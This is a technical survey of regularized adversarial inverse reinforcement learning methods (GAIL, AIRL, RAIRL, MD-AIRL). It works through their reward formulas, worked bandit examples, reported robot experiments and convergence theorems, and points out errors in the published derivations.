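Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon derived generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) from maximum-entropy IRL by adding a convex penalty ψ on the learned cost function. They proved that an agent trained on the resulting cost minimizes ψ*(d_π − d_E) − H(π), where ψ* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Without the penalty, the agent has to match the expert's state-action visits exactly. This is a bad goal when data are limited, because the agent would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the recordings, and most pairs are missing. GAIL uses a penalty whose conjugate is the Jensen-Shannon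 divergence up to a constant.

GAIL's classifier doesn't recover the expert's reward. Once the learner visits states and actions as often as the expert does, the classifier's output D is ½ everywhere, so the reward −log D is constant. With an entropy bonus, only a uniform policy is optimal for a constant reward.

### AIRL: putting the policy inside the classifier

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu and colleagues, solves this problem by building the learner's policy into the classifier. Here D is the probability that a pair came from the expert:

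D(s,a) = exp r(s,a) / ( exp r(s,a) + π(a|s) ) = σ( r(s,a) − log π(a|s) )

As before, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the expression inside σ is called the logit. The learner's policy is known, so classifier training adjusts only r. When the learner matches the expert, D is still ½ everywhere, but now this means r = log π_E, the gradient reward for Shannon entropy at λ = 1.

The learner maximizes log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to r − log π. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the learner is solving the Shannon-regularized problem with reward r.

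Fu and colleagues adapted their classifier from a 2016 proposal by Chelsea Finn and others. The original compared whole trajectories, which Fu and colleagues found too noisy to train well. They justify their version by showing that the classifier's gradient matches the maximum-likelihood gradient of maximum-entropy IRL when the learner is optimal for r. But the proof treats exp r(s,a) as the probability of action a, so it is exact only if exp r sums to one over the actions in each state. This holds at the solution but usually not earlier in training. In the version meant for transfer to new environments, r also contains a learned shaping term.

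### RAIRL: the best reward for a fixed learner

Regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL), by Jeon and colleagues, replaces log π in the logit with the gradient reward of the learner's own policy:

D(s,a) = σ( r(s,a) − t(s,a;π) )

With Shannon entropy and λ = 1, this is AIRL's classifier.

To find the best r for a fixed learner, take one pair (s,a) and let x be its logit. The pair contributes d_E log σ(x) + d_π log(1 − σ(x)) to the classifier's objective. The derivative with respect to x is d_E(1 − σ(x)) − d_π σ(x), which is zero when σ(x) = d_E/(d_E + d_π), or x = log(d_E/d_π). The best reward is therefore

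r̂(s,a) = t(s,a;π) + log( d_E(s,a)/d_π(s,a) )

The logarithm is zero for every state-action pair only when the learner visits each pair as often as the expert does. Then π equals π_E in every state the expert visits, and r̂ equals t(s,a;π_E). Until then, r̂ combines a term from the learner's policy with a correction for visiting pairs more or less often than the expert, and the expert need not be optimal for r̂.

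For Shannon entropy at λ = 1, the learner's action probabilities cancel, leaving

r̂(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( ν_E(s)/ν_π(s) )

where ν is the total weight of a state. Suppose the expert courier takes the roads in proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the learner chooses uniformly. At the depot, r̂ is already log π_E. The learner reaches the second stop slightly too often, with a weight of 0.030 compared with the expert's 0.027, so r̂ is −0.11 there. Under log π_E it would be zero, because the stop offers only one action.

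### The training loop

RAIRL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy π and store the transitions it produces.
2. Train the reward network r_θ by logistic regression, with label 1 for expert pairs, label 0 for learner pairs, and logit r_θ(s,a) − t(s,a;π).
3. Improve π with regularized actor-critic, using r_θ as the reward.

If training succeeds, π approximates the expert's policy and r_θ approximates t(s,a;π_E).

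Regularized actor-critic, by Li and colleagues, is Soft Actor-Critic adapted to their family of regularizers, each defined by a function φ. Its critic is a network Q that estimates action values. For each stored transition from s to s′, the algorithm samples a new action a′ from the current policy and moves Q(s,a) towards

r(s,a) + γ [ Q̄(s′,a′) + λφ(π(a′|s′)) ]

This is a sampled version of the update for evaluating a policy, T_π,Ω. Q̄ is a copy of the critic whose weights follow slowly, which steadies training. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a policy that seeks high values also seeks out overestimates. The actor, which is the policy network, then changes to increase the average of Q(s,a) + λφ(π(a|s)). (The published formula for this step has φ(π(a|s)) where Q's second argument should be a.)

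*A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* proves that policy evaluation converges for general regularizers if the critic is linear in fixed features, but its result for policy improvement covers only entropy regularization. Neither result applies to RAIRL, which uses neural networks and changes the reward during training.

In experiments on simulated robots, Jeon and colleagues subtract a running average from the rewards before training the critic. They argue that a constant shift can't affect the optimal policy. This is true if every episode lasts forever, or if the shift also applies after the episode ends. But if a fall ends the episode and all rewards stop, adding a constant to each step's reward changes the value of staying upright.

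### What the policy step optimizes

In the third step, the reward comes from a classifier trained against the previous policy, π_i. Assuming this reward is the optimal r̂, Jeon and colleagues split the learner's objective into two terms:

E_{d_π}[ r̂ − Ω(π) ] = −E_{d_π}[ D_Ω(π‖π_i) ] − KL(d_π‖d_E)

According to this equation, the learner moves towards the expert while staying close to its previous policy. But r̂ contains log(d_E/d_{π_i}), which uses the old policy's visits, while KL(d_π‖d_E) uses the new policy's. Substituting r̂ gives a third term:

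E_{d_π}[ r̂ − Ω(π) ] = −E_{d_π}[ D_Ω(π‖π_i) ] − KL(d_π‖d_E) + KL(d_π‖d_{π_i})

The missing term rewards the learner for moving away from its previous visits, so it works against the conservative first term. The missing term and its gradient are both zero at π = π_i, so the published split has the right value and gradient at the current policy but can be badly wrong further away. The gradient of the first term is also zero at π_i, so a very small step from π_i just reduces KL(d_π‖d_E), whatever the regularizer.

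For Shannon entropy at λ = 1, the missing term cancels the conservative term and leaves KL(ν_π‖ν_{π_i}). This remainder can make the learner overshoot. If the uniform courier fully optimizes the r̂ computed above, her new policy is (0.51, 0.28, 0.21). Her probability of taking road B falls from one third to 28%, below the expert's 30%.

The effect can be much larger with other regularizers. Suppose the problem is a bandit, which has a single state, and the expert chooses among four actions with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The learner starts from the uniform policy with λ = 1. Under Shannon entropy, r̂ equals log π_E from the start, and a full policy step gives the expert's policy exactly. The table shows the results under Tsallis entropy with k = 1/2 and q = 2.

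| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| t for the uniform learner | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| log(π_E/π) | −0.92 | −0.22 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Learned reward r̂ | −1.29 | −0.60 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Target t(·;π_E) | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| Full step on r̂ | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Full step on the published split | 0.119 | 0.215 | 0.297 | 0.369 |

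After one step, the learner drops two actions that the expert takes 30% of the time, whereas under the published split that step would take it most of the way to the expert. In the next round, those actions appear only in the expert's data, so the log ratio for them is infinite and no optimal reward exists. A real network would output some large number instead, and the learner might swing back to the dropped actions.

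Small steps avoid this. Suppose the learner moves only a tenth of the way from its current policy to the full-step policy in each round. After the first round, its policy is (0.225, 0.225, 0.261, 0.289), so every action still appears in both of the classifier's datasets. If the classifier is retrained to its optimum each round, after ten rounds every probability is within 0.005 of the expert's and every reward is within 0.01 of its target.

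A higher temperature also shortens the step. Jeon and colleagues' bandit experiment uses λ = 5 and k = 1. With these values, a full step from the uniform policy gives the policy (0.17, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31). Under Shannon entropy, a full step in a bandit multiplies the error in log π by 1 − 1/λ, ignoring a constant shared by all actions, so full steps converge only if λ is above ½.

On the simulated robots, λ was only 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, so RAIRL relied on the policy changing slowly between classifier updates. GAIL and AIRL used Trust Region Policy Optimization, which explicitly limits the size of each policy update. Regularized actor-critic has no such limit, so the learning rate had to be low enough to keep the policy updates small.

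A low temperature also makes the reward harder to recover. Under Shannon entropy at λ = 10⁻⁴, the target is 10⁻⁴ log π_E, so rewards for different actions typically differ by a few ten-thousandths. An error of 0.01 in the logit, which moves the classifier's output only from 0.5 to 0.5025, would hide these differences.

### What each method matches

Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, had already taken GAIL beyond Shannon entropy. They kept its classifier but gave the learner a bonus for Tsallis entropy with k = 1/2 and q = 2, which leads to sparsemax policies. (Their algorithm box omits the minus sign in the learner's reward, −log D, but the text includes it.)

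For continuous actions, the policy is a mixture of Gaussians whose weights are set by a sparsemax, which can switch some of them off. The Tsallis entropy of this mixture has a closed form, while the Shannon entropy does not and must be approximated. The Tsallis entropy increases as the centres move apart, so the entropy bonus discourages the Gaussians from collapsing into one. This helps when an expert has several distinct ways of doing a task.

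The table compares the policies that the four methods aim for in the bandit, with a weight of 1 on each regularizer.

| Method | What the learner minimizes | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | JS(d_π, d_E) minus Shannon entropy | (0.19, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30) |
| Tsallis imitation learning | JS(d_π, d_E) minus Tsallis entropy | (0.14, 0.22, 0.29, 0.35) |
| AIRL | KL(d_π‖d_E), for small steps | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
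| RAIRL | KL(d_π‖d_E), for small steps | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |

In GAIL and Tsallis imitation learning, the entropy bonus pulls the learner from the expert's policy towards the uniform policy. The classifier's final reward then explains this compromise policy rather than the expert's. AIRL and RAIRL avoid the pull because their learned reward offsets the regularizer. GAIL can match the expert exactly if λ is zero, but its reward is then the uninformative constant. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* set λ to zero on all but one of its tasks.

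The sparsemax learner doesn't drop any action here, though its regularizer would allow it. As an action the expert uses becomes rarer in the learner's policy, the slope of the Jensen-Shannon divergence grows without bound, so dropping the action is never worthwhile. If the learner instead uses a pair that the expert never does, KL(d_π‖d_E) is infinite, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence as defined here is at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

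### Two forms of reward network

Jeon and colleagues tried two designs for r_θ. The unstructured model is an ordinary neural network that can output any number for each state and action. The density-based model has the same form as the gradient reward:

r_θ(s,a) = −λf′(p_θ(a|s)) + B_θ(s)

As before, f(x) = xφ(x). The network p_θ outputs a probability distribution over actions but is separate from the learner's policy, and B_θ adds one number per state. The published version omits λ, which is correct only when λ = 1. The model equals the target when p_θ is the expert's policy and B_θ is λ times the reward baseline.

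The designs differ most for actions that the expert never takes. For example, if the expert's policy is (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3), with the same Tsallis regularizer at λ = 1, the target is (−0.78, −0.78, −0.44, −0.11). Once the learner has matched the expert, neither dataset contains the first two actions, so nothing corrects the unstructured model's rewards for them.

Jeon and colleagues attribute the density-based model's advantage to its softmax layer, which forces the probabilities to sum to one. That constraint isn't enough, because B_θ can compensate for a wrong p_θ. With p_θ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.233, 0.567) and B_θ raised by 0.1, the model still gives the correct rewards for the last two actions but −0.58 for the first two.

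Data from earlier in training can supply the missing information. While the learner still tries the first two actions, the classifier pushes their rewards down because the expert never takes them. The unstructured model has no lower limit, so its rewards may fall far below the target. In the density-based model, the probabilities can't fall below zero, and as they approach zero, the rewards approach the target of −0.78. Under Shannon entropy, the rewards have no such limit because the target is minus infinity.

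This lower limit comes from the formula, not from evidence about the expert. Any lower reward would fit too, as with the courier's road C. The model also restricts rewards during training. With this regularizer, the rewards of two actions in the same state can differ by at most λ, but the best reward against the uniform learner in the earlier bandit had a gap of 1.39 at λ = 1. The model can therefore represent the final target but not every classifier that is optimal during training.

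### Closed forms for Gaussian policies

The closed forms that Jeon and colleagues found for Tsallis entropy and independent Gaussian components cover both the reward baseline and the Bregman divergence. Let component i have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and let cᵢ = 2.507σᵢ, where 2.507 is the square root of twice the number pi. The peak density of the component is then 1/cᵢ. The formulas depend on the integral of π(a|s)^q over all actions, which is

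M = ∏ᵢ cᵢ^(1−q) / √q

The Tsallis entropy, reward baseline and gradient reward are

T = k(1 − M)/(q−1)

(q−1)T − k = −kM

t(s,a;π) = λk { 1 − M − q(1 − π(a|s)^(q−1))/(q−1) }

For the Bregman divergence from a second Gaussian policy π̂, let μ̂ᵢ, σ̂ᵢ, ĉᵢ and M̂ be its corresponding quantities, and let vᵢ = σ̂ᵢ² + (q−1)σᵢ². Then

D_Ω(π‖π̂) = λk/(q−1) × { M − qC + (q−1)M̂ }

C = ∏ᵢ ĉᵢ^(1−q) × (σ̂ᵢ/√vᵢ) × exp( −(q−1)(μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²/(2vᵢ) )

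C is the integral of π(a|s) π̂(a|s)^(q−1) over actions. The published formula for C omits a factor of ½ from one logarithm. At q = 1, the integrand is just the density π(a|s), so C must equal 1, but the published formula gives the product of the standard deviations.

These formulas don't apply to the policies in standard Soft Actor-Critic, which pass a Gaussian sample through the tanh function to keep actions within bounds. Jeon and colleagues moved the tanh into the simulated environment, so the policy stayed Gaussian.

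They plotted the divergence for one component and found that the low region around the expert narrows as q increases. They concluded that a larger q requires a closer match to the expert's mean and variance. The formula also shows a drawback. If q = 2 and both policies have the same standard deviation σ, the divergence is

2λkM { 1 − exp( −(μ − μ̂)²/(4σ²) ) }

This divergence reaches 63% of its maximum when the means are 2σ apart and 99.8% when they are 5σ apart. Beyond that it is almost flat, so it gives a distant learner little indication of which way to move, whereas KL divergence gets steeper with distance.

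The size of the reward also depends heavily on q. For a policy with eight action components, each with σ = 0.05, setting λ = 10⁻⁶, k = 1 and q = 2 gives a gradient reward of about 32 for the average action and about −1 for actions far from it. Under Shannon entropy (q = 1), the reward for the average action is only 0.000017. Jeon and colleagues compare q = 1, 1.5 and 2 but list a single λ for each robot, so changing q in their experiments also changes the scale of the target reward.

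## Experiments with RAIRL and a mirror-descent variant

Jeon and colleagues tested RAIRL on a four-armed bandit, a two-dimensional navigation task and four simulated robots. In the bandit they compared the learned reward with the gradient reward t. In the other two settings they also trained new agents on the learned reward and measured how closely these agents copied the expert. Each result comes from five runs.

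The experiments cover Shannon entropy, Tsallis entropy and the exponential, cosine and sine regularizers. In the bandit and the navigation task, the sine regularizer has θ = π/2, for which Ω is not convex everywhere.

### Recovering a known reward in a bandit

The dense expert pulls the four arms with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and the sparse expert with (0, 0, 1/3, 2/3). With Tsallis entropy (q = 2, k = 1) and λ = 5, the target rewards are (−5.5, −4.5, −3.5, −2.5) for the dense expert and (−7.78, −7.78, −4.44, −1.11) for the sparse one.

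Both the unstructured and the density-based reward networks recovered the dense expert's rewards. For the sparse expert, only the density-based network recovered the rewards of the two arms that expert did not use. Demonstrations usually leave out many actions, so Jeon and colleagues conclude that the density-based design is necessary for learning correct rewards.

If the network's reward for an unused arm is too low, the expert's policy remains optimal, but a reward that is too high can make an agent pull that arm. For example, if the network gives both unused arms −6 instead of −7.78, an agent trained on its rewards will pull each of them 9% of the time.

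### Bermuda World

In the navigation task, Bermuda World, the agent starts at a random point between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis and moves in one of eight directions. The expert has three targets, at (−5, 10), (0, 10) and (5, 10). It picks a target with probability roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of its distance, then moves in the direction that points most nearly at that target. From (0, 0), it goes straight up 44% of the time and along each upward diagonal 28% of the time.

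Jeon and colleagues gave RAIRL 1,000 demonstrations. They measured imitation by the Bregman divergence of the learner's policy from the expert's, averaged over states from 30 of the learner's trajectories. The expert never uses more than three directions in a state, so under Shannon entropy the divergence is infinite for any learner that gives another direction some probability. A finite score then requires a numerical floor on the expert's probabilities.

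The two networks imitated the expert about equally well. Jeon and colleagues then trained randomly initialized agents on the learned rewards, and the agents trained on the density-based network's reward ended up closer to the expert. In the best cases, the divergence from the expert was comparable to that of behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. RAIRL therefore had no clear advantage as an imitation method here, but unlike cloning, it also produced a reward.

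Jeon and colleagues tried λ = 1, 5 and 10 and found that values above 1 gave better rewards, probably because the target reward grows in proportion to λ, while the classifier's errors may not. They list λ = 1 for training the new agents, so a reward learned at λ = 5 has to be divided by 5 first. Without that step, even a perfect reward would make an agent at (0, 0) go straight up 86% of the time under Tsallis entropy (q = 2).

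### Simulated robots

The third experiment used the MuJoCo physics simulator, 100 demonstrations per robot, and Tsallis entropy with q = 1 (Shannon entropy), 1.5 and 2.

| Robot | λ | Training steps | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.0001 | 1 million | Expert level |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0001 | 1 million | Expert level |
| Walker2d | 0.000001 | 1 million | Expert level |
| Ant | 0.000001 | 2 million | Below the expert |

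The learner reached the expert's score on the first three robots with either network and every value of q, but not on Ant. There, the unstructured network did much better than the density-based one, the reverse of the bandit result.

Learners with equal scores could still have quite different policies. Jeon and colleagues measured each learner's divergence from the expert using the Bregman divergences for q = 1, 1.5 and 2. In most cases, training with q = 2 gave the smallest divergence on all three measures and training with q = 1 gave the largest. They attribute this to the narrower low region of the q = 2 divergence, which means a policy must match the expert more closely to keep the divergence low.

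The scale of the reward is another possible explanation. Because λ was fixed, raising q also made the target reward for a narrow Gaussian policy vary far more between actions. A classifier can learn large differences more easily than tiny ones.

Jeon and colleagues treat q = 1 as equivalent to AIRL, but AIRL uses λ = 1. At λ = 0.0001 the policy term almost disappears from the classifier's logit, which makes the method closer to GAIL. The result is therefore weak evidence that Tsallis entropy works better than AIRL.

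### Good imitation is not evidence of a usable reward

When Jeon and colleagues trained new agents on the rewards learned for the robots, the divergence from the expert did not fall properly. They attribute this to probability densities, which, unlike the probabilities of discrete actions, can exceed 1 and grow arbitrarily large, causing high variance in training. The very small λ may also have contributed, at least under Shannon entropy, where a small λ makes the target reward hard to recover. They did not test these explanations separately.

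RAIRL can imitate well without learning a usable reward because the learner never trains on the final reward alone. In each round, the classifier compares the expert with the current learner, and the reward includes a correction for their differences. Over many rounds, these corrections can lead the learner to the expert's policy even if the final reward could not do so alone. GAIL is the extreme case, because its reward becomes constant once imitation is perfect.

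A new agent begins with random behaviour, so it reaches states and tries actions that the final learner had long abandoned and for which the reward network had little recent data. If the network gives some of these states and actions a high reward, the new agent will pursue them.

An expert-level score on Walker2d is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward describes what the expert was doing. Anyone who wants to use the reward for interpretation or further training has to test it separately. A minimum test is to train a new agent on the reward in the original environment, and the Bermuda World rewards did reasonably well on it. Passing this test wouldn't show that the reward works in other environments, since even a perfect copy of t leads an agent to repeat the expert's old choices.

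Other researchers have tested learned rewards separately. *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) compares agents trained during IRL with agents trained from scratch on the final reward. *BC-IRL* (2023) proposes a method for learning rewards that generalize, and the method's success rate in difficult new settings was more than twice that of the baseline IRL methods.

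### Moving the reward in small steps

In *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) address the problem that a learner has only an estimate of the expert's policy, which changes from round to round and may be poor if demonstrations are few or noisy. Their algorithm, MD-AIRL, therefore moves the reward only part of the way towards each new estimate.

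Let π_i be the learner's policy in round i, π̂_i the current estimate of the expert's policy, and η_i the step size. In every state, the next target policy is

π_{i+1} = argmin over p of { η_i D_Ω(p‖π̂_i) + (1−η_i) D_Ω(p‖π_i) }

and the new reward is its gradient reward, t(s,a;π_{i+1}). The learner then trains on this reward to reach π_{i+1}. Mirror-descent policy iteration likewise penalizes divergence from the current policy, but there the reward is fixed, whereas here it changes every round.

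To solve for the minimum, note that the derivative of D_Ω(p‖π) with respect to p is ∇Ω(p) − ∇Ω(π). If every action has positive probability, setting the weighted sum of the two derivatives to zero gives

∇Ω(π_{i+1}) = (1−η_i) ∇Ω(π_i) + η_i ∇Ω(π̂_i)

up to a constant shared by all actions in the state. The gradient reward differs from ∇Ω only by such a constant. The reward gaps between actions therefore move a fraction η_i of the way from those that fit the current policy to those that fit the estimated expert.

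Suppose the courier's apprentice chooses roads uniformly, the estimate of the courier's policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and η = ½. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 2, the apprentice's next policy is the ordinary average of the two policies, (0.417, 0.317, 0.267). Under Shannon entropy, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, which is (0.415, 0.322, 0.263). With η = 1, the apprentice would adopt the latest estimate, including its errors. With η = 2, the Tsallis update would overshoot the estimate and give (0.667, 0.267, 0.067).

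### How MD-AIRL estimates the expert

MD-AIRL trains two classifiers. One takes only states as input, and its ideal logit d(s) is the log of the ratio between how often the expert and the learner visit state s. The other takes both states and actions as input, and its logit is log(π̂(a|s)/π(a|s)) + d(s). The best π̂ here is the expert's policy. The learner's reward is the gradient reward from the mirror-descent step plus d(s), which draws the learner towards the states that the expert visits.

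RAIRL adds the log ratio for state-action pairs directly to t. In the earlier four-action example with Tsallis entropy, this made a uniform learner drop two actions that the expert uses. MD-AIRL uses the log ratio for actions only to estimate the expert's policy, then computes the reward that suits the chosen regularizer. Starting from the same uniform policy, with a perfect classifier and η = ½, its next target policy is (0.175, 0.225, 0.275, 0.325), halfway to the expert's.

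The extra term d(s) vanishes when the learner visits each state as often as the expert does. Until then, the reward depends partly on which states this learner visits. Han and colleagues call this the reward's "impurity" and list it as a limitation.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

If the estimates are consistent with a single expert policy that the learner can represent, the learner converges to that policy whenever the step sizes add up to infinity. A constant step size then makes the divergence shrink geometrically.

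If the estimates keep fluctuating, the step sizes must also approach zero. Han and colleagues prove that with η_i = 4/(i+1), the expected divergence from the limiting policy falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of rounds. They also prove that the policy converges with probability one if the squared step sizes have a finite sum.

With Tsallis entropy at q = 2 and η_i = 1/i, the policy after N rounds is the plain average of the N estimates. If the estimates' errors are independent, the expected squared error of this average falls like 1/N.

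The limiting policy π_* satisfies ∇Ω(π_*) = E[∇Ω(π̂_i)], so it may differ from the expert's policy. Averaging removes fluctuations in the estimates but not their bias, and the regularizer determines the kind of average. Suppose there are two actions, and the estimated probability of the first alternates between 0.9 and 0.5. The limit is 0.7 under Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and 0.75 under Shannon entropy.

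The theorems assume that Ω is strongly convex, its gradient changes at a limited rate, and the Bregman divergence is bounded. They also assume that the learner visits every state and reaches the new target policy in each round. Shannon entropy violates the conditions on the gradient and the divergence when probabilities can be zero, so Han and colleagues propose excluding such policies. For continuous actions, they exclude policies with very low entropy.

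Han and colleagues also state a regret bound of order 1/N. Regret here is the learner's average divergence from the estimates, minus the lowest average that a fixed policy could have achieved. The bound holds with a constant step size if the estimates are exact, because a geometric series has a finite sum. For fluctuating estimates, they infer the bound from a proposition that proves convergence but gives no rate.

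That inference is wrong. In the averaging example (k = ½, λ = 1), the expected excess in round i is about v/(2i), where v is the variance of each estimate, summed over the actions. Over N rounds, this adds up to about (v/2) ln N, so the average regret falls like (ln N)/N, slightly more slowly than the stated bound. The 1/N result for the final policy is unaffected.

### MD-AIRL compared with RAIRL

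Han and colleagues first varied the step size η in a small problem with Gaussian policies, using 100 updates and averaging over ten trials. Under Shannon entropy, the final divergence was 0.086 with η fixed at 1 and 0.007 when η fell from 1 to 0.1. When η fell to 0.01 instead, the divergence was 0.015, probably because the later steps were too small to make much progress within 100 updates. The best schedule also depended on the regularizer. For Tsallis entropy with q = 2, a constant η of 0.2 gave a divergence of 0.018, slightly better than the 0.021 from the falling schedule.

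They then compared MD-AIRL with RAIRL, using the density-based network, in bandits with 100 to 10,000 actions and batches of only 16 samples. The table gives the final divergence multiplied by the number of actions for three of the five regularizers, over five runs.

| | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, RAIRL | 2.55 ± 1.59 | 0.21 ± 0.13 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |
| 100 actions, MD-AIRL | 2.28 ± 1.20 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
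| 1,000 actions, RAIRL | 140.3 ± 87.5 | 0.55 ± 0.13 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| 1,000 actions, MD-AIRL | 125.3 ± 61 | 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 10,000 actions, RAIRL | no result | 4.95 ± 2.3 | 0.21 ± 0.6 |
| 10,000 actions, MD-AIRL | no result | 4.21 ± 0.2 | 0.05 ± 0.1 |

MD-AIRL had a lower average divergence than RAIRL in all 14 comparisons with results, including those for the exponential and sine regularizers. Its advantage was clearest with 1,000 actions under the exponential and Tsallis regularizers, where its divergence was less than half of RAIRL's. Values can't be compared across regularizers because each regularizer uses its own divergence.

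Han and colleagues compared MD-AIRL with RAIRL on the four robots, using four values of q and either 4 or 100 demonstrations, for a total of 32 configurations. MD-AIRL had a higher average score and less variation than RAIRL in 30 of them. With 4 demonstrations, its training curves were also steadier.

The experiments used sets of 100 demonstrations, made suboptimal by adding Gaussian noise at a level of 0.01 or 0.5. The scores given here are for the 0.5 level.

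| Robot | RAIRL, Shannon | MD-AIRL, Shannon | RAIRL, Tsallis | MD-AIRL, Tsallis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,574 ± 508 | 3,653 ± 268 | 3,576 ± 516 | 3,701 ± 206 |
| Walker2d | 2,451 ± 1,393 | 3,253 ± 1,396 | 2,435 ± 1,555 | 3,094 ± 964 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,217 ± 661 | 4,337 ± 106 | 4,217 ± 248 | 4,247 ± 267 |
| Ant | 3,778 ± 506 | 4,284 ± 330 | 3,660 ± 509 | 4,127 ± 457 |

MD-AIRL had the higher average score in all 16 comparisons across both noise levels, but in 14 of them its lead was smaller than the spread of RAIRL's scores. When the noise increased, MD-AIRL lost fewer points in seven of the eight pairings of robot and regularizer. The exception was Walker2d with Tsallis entropy, where MD-AIRL lost 531 points and RAIRL lost 297.

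These results consistently point in the same direction, so the improvement is probably real, though usually modest. Its cause is less clear, because MD-AIRL differs from RAIRL in both the mirror-descent step and the separate classifier for states. Han and colleagues also set λ to 0.01 for three robots and 0.001 for Ant, between 100 and 10,000 times the values in the original RAIRL experiments. In their runs with the lower noise level, RAIRL scored 4,494 on Ant under Shannon entropy, within 4% of MD-AIRL. RAIRL's earlier failure on Ant may therefore have come from its settings or implementation.

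All the robot results measure the trained learner. Han and colleagues did not report training new agents on MD-AIRL's final rewards, so their results do not show whether smaller steps fix the failure that Jeon and colleagues found.

### Few successors with other regularizers

No one seems to have independently replicated RAIRL's reward-retraining experiments as of late 2026. Han and colleagues came closest by running RAIRL as a baseline, but they repeated only the imitation part on the robots. The main later work on IRL with another regularizer is theoretical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used Tsallis entropy with index ½, which is more common in bandit research, and obtained better worst-case guarantees for transfer than with Shannon entropy.

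Most of the recent IRL methods keep Shannon entropy. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) assumes that the expert follows the Shannon-regularized optimal policy and sets λ = 1 throughout. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) also assumes entropy regularization and uses least squares to select one reward among the many that fit.

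"Regularized" in a title can also refer to a penalty on the reward instead of the policy. *RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) uses maximum-entropy IRL and adds a squared penalty that keeps the learned rewards within bounds that adapt during training.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) is closer to MD-AIRL because it also updates the reward by mirror descent. Its divergence is a weighted sum of squared changes in the reward at state-action pairs from the expert's demonstrations and the learner's past behaviour. The total weight increases every round, so the same change in the reward is penalized more heavily as training continues. MD-AIRL's updates also slow down over time, but it measures each update by the change in the policy.

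## Errors from limited data and from the wrong regularizer

The gradient reward t depends on the expert's policy and on the regularizer. An observer has to estimate the policy from a finite record of behaviour and usually assumes the regularizer. More data reduces error in the estimated policy, but it doesn't correct a wrong regularizer.

### How an error in the policy reaches the reward

Suppose the observer's estimate of the policy in some state is π + δ, where the errors δ(a) sum to zero. To first order, t changes by

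h(a) − ⟨π, h⟩, with h = ∇²Ω(π) δ

Here ∇²Ω is the matrix of second derivatives of Ω, so the curvature of Ω determines how much t magnifies the error. For Shannon entropy, h(a) is λδ(a)/π(a), and its mean under π is zero. Dividing by π(a) makes the recovered rewards of rare actions very sensitive to errors in their probabilities. Mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.005 changes the reward by λ ln 2, or about 0.69 at λ = 1.

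For quadratic Tsallis entropy (q = 2, k = 1/2), h(a) is λδ(a). The same mistake changes the action's reward by 0.005, not counting a shift shared by all actions in the state. With q = 1.5 and k = 2/3, that change is 0.059. The quadratic Tsallis reward always lies between −λ and 0, so a mistake can change it by at most λ. The Shannon reward has no lower limit and falls to minus infinity if the estimated probability is zero.

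An action with probability 0.01 is absent from 37% of samples of 100 choices. If the observer estimates probabilities by counting, reducing the standard error of that action's recovered reward to 0.1 under Shannon entropy takes about 9,900 visits to the state. Under quadratic Tsallis entropy, the standard error is about 0.01 after 100 visits.

The two rewards rest on different assumptions about the agent, so these figures don't make Tsallis entropy the better choice. If the agent has a Shannon penalty, it takes an action half as often when the action's value falls by 0.69. In the Tsallis reward, that fall appears as 0.005. The Tsallis reward is insensitive to sampling errors in rare actions for the same reason it is insensitive to real differences in their value. More data would make it a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The Tsallis reward also doesn't improve imitation, because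 an agent trained on t(·;π + δ) with the matching regularizer adopts the policy π + δ whichever regularizer is used.

### How quickly the error shrinks with more data

Recent guarantees for Shannon entropy mostly avoid the division by small probabilities because they average the squared error over the expert's choices. When the errors are small, this average for λ ln π is about 2λ² times the KL divergence between the true and estimated policies, which maximum-likelihood estimation controls well. However, the average can be small even when the error for a rare action is large. An error of 1 in the reward of an action with probability 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the average.

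Belomestny and colleagues study an observer who sees one long trajectory with continuous states and finitely many actions, and knows the discount factor and the temperature λ. The observer estimates the policy π by maximum likelihood, computes λ ln π from the estimate, and adds the shaping term that minimizes the average squared reward. This last step is an orthogonal projection, so it can't enlarge the error from estimating the policy.

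If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the expert's policy, the average squared error falls as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of steps. The smallest probability α that the model allows affects the bound only through ln(1/α). If the observer knows only that the action values are smooth, the error falls as N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β measures the smoothness and d is the dimension of the state. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order in N, up to logarithmic factors, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. These rates assume an exact projection. When the transitions are unknown, the observer has to approximate the projection, which adds error. The paper reports no experiments.

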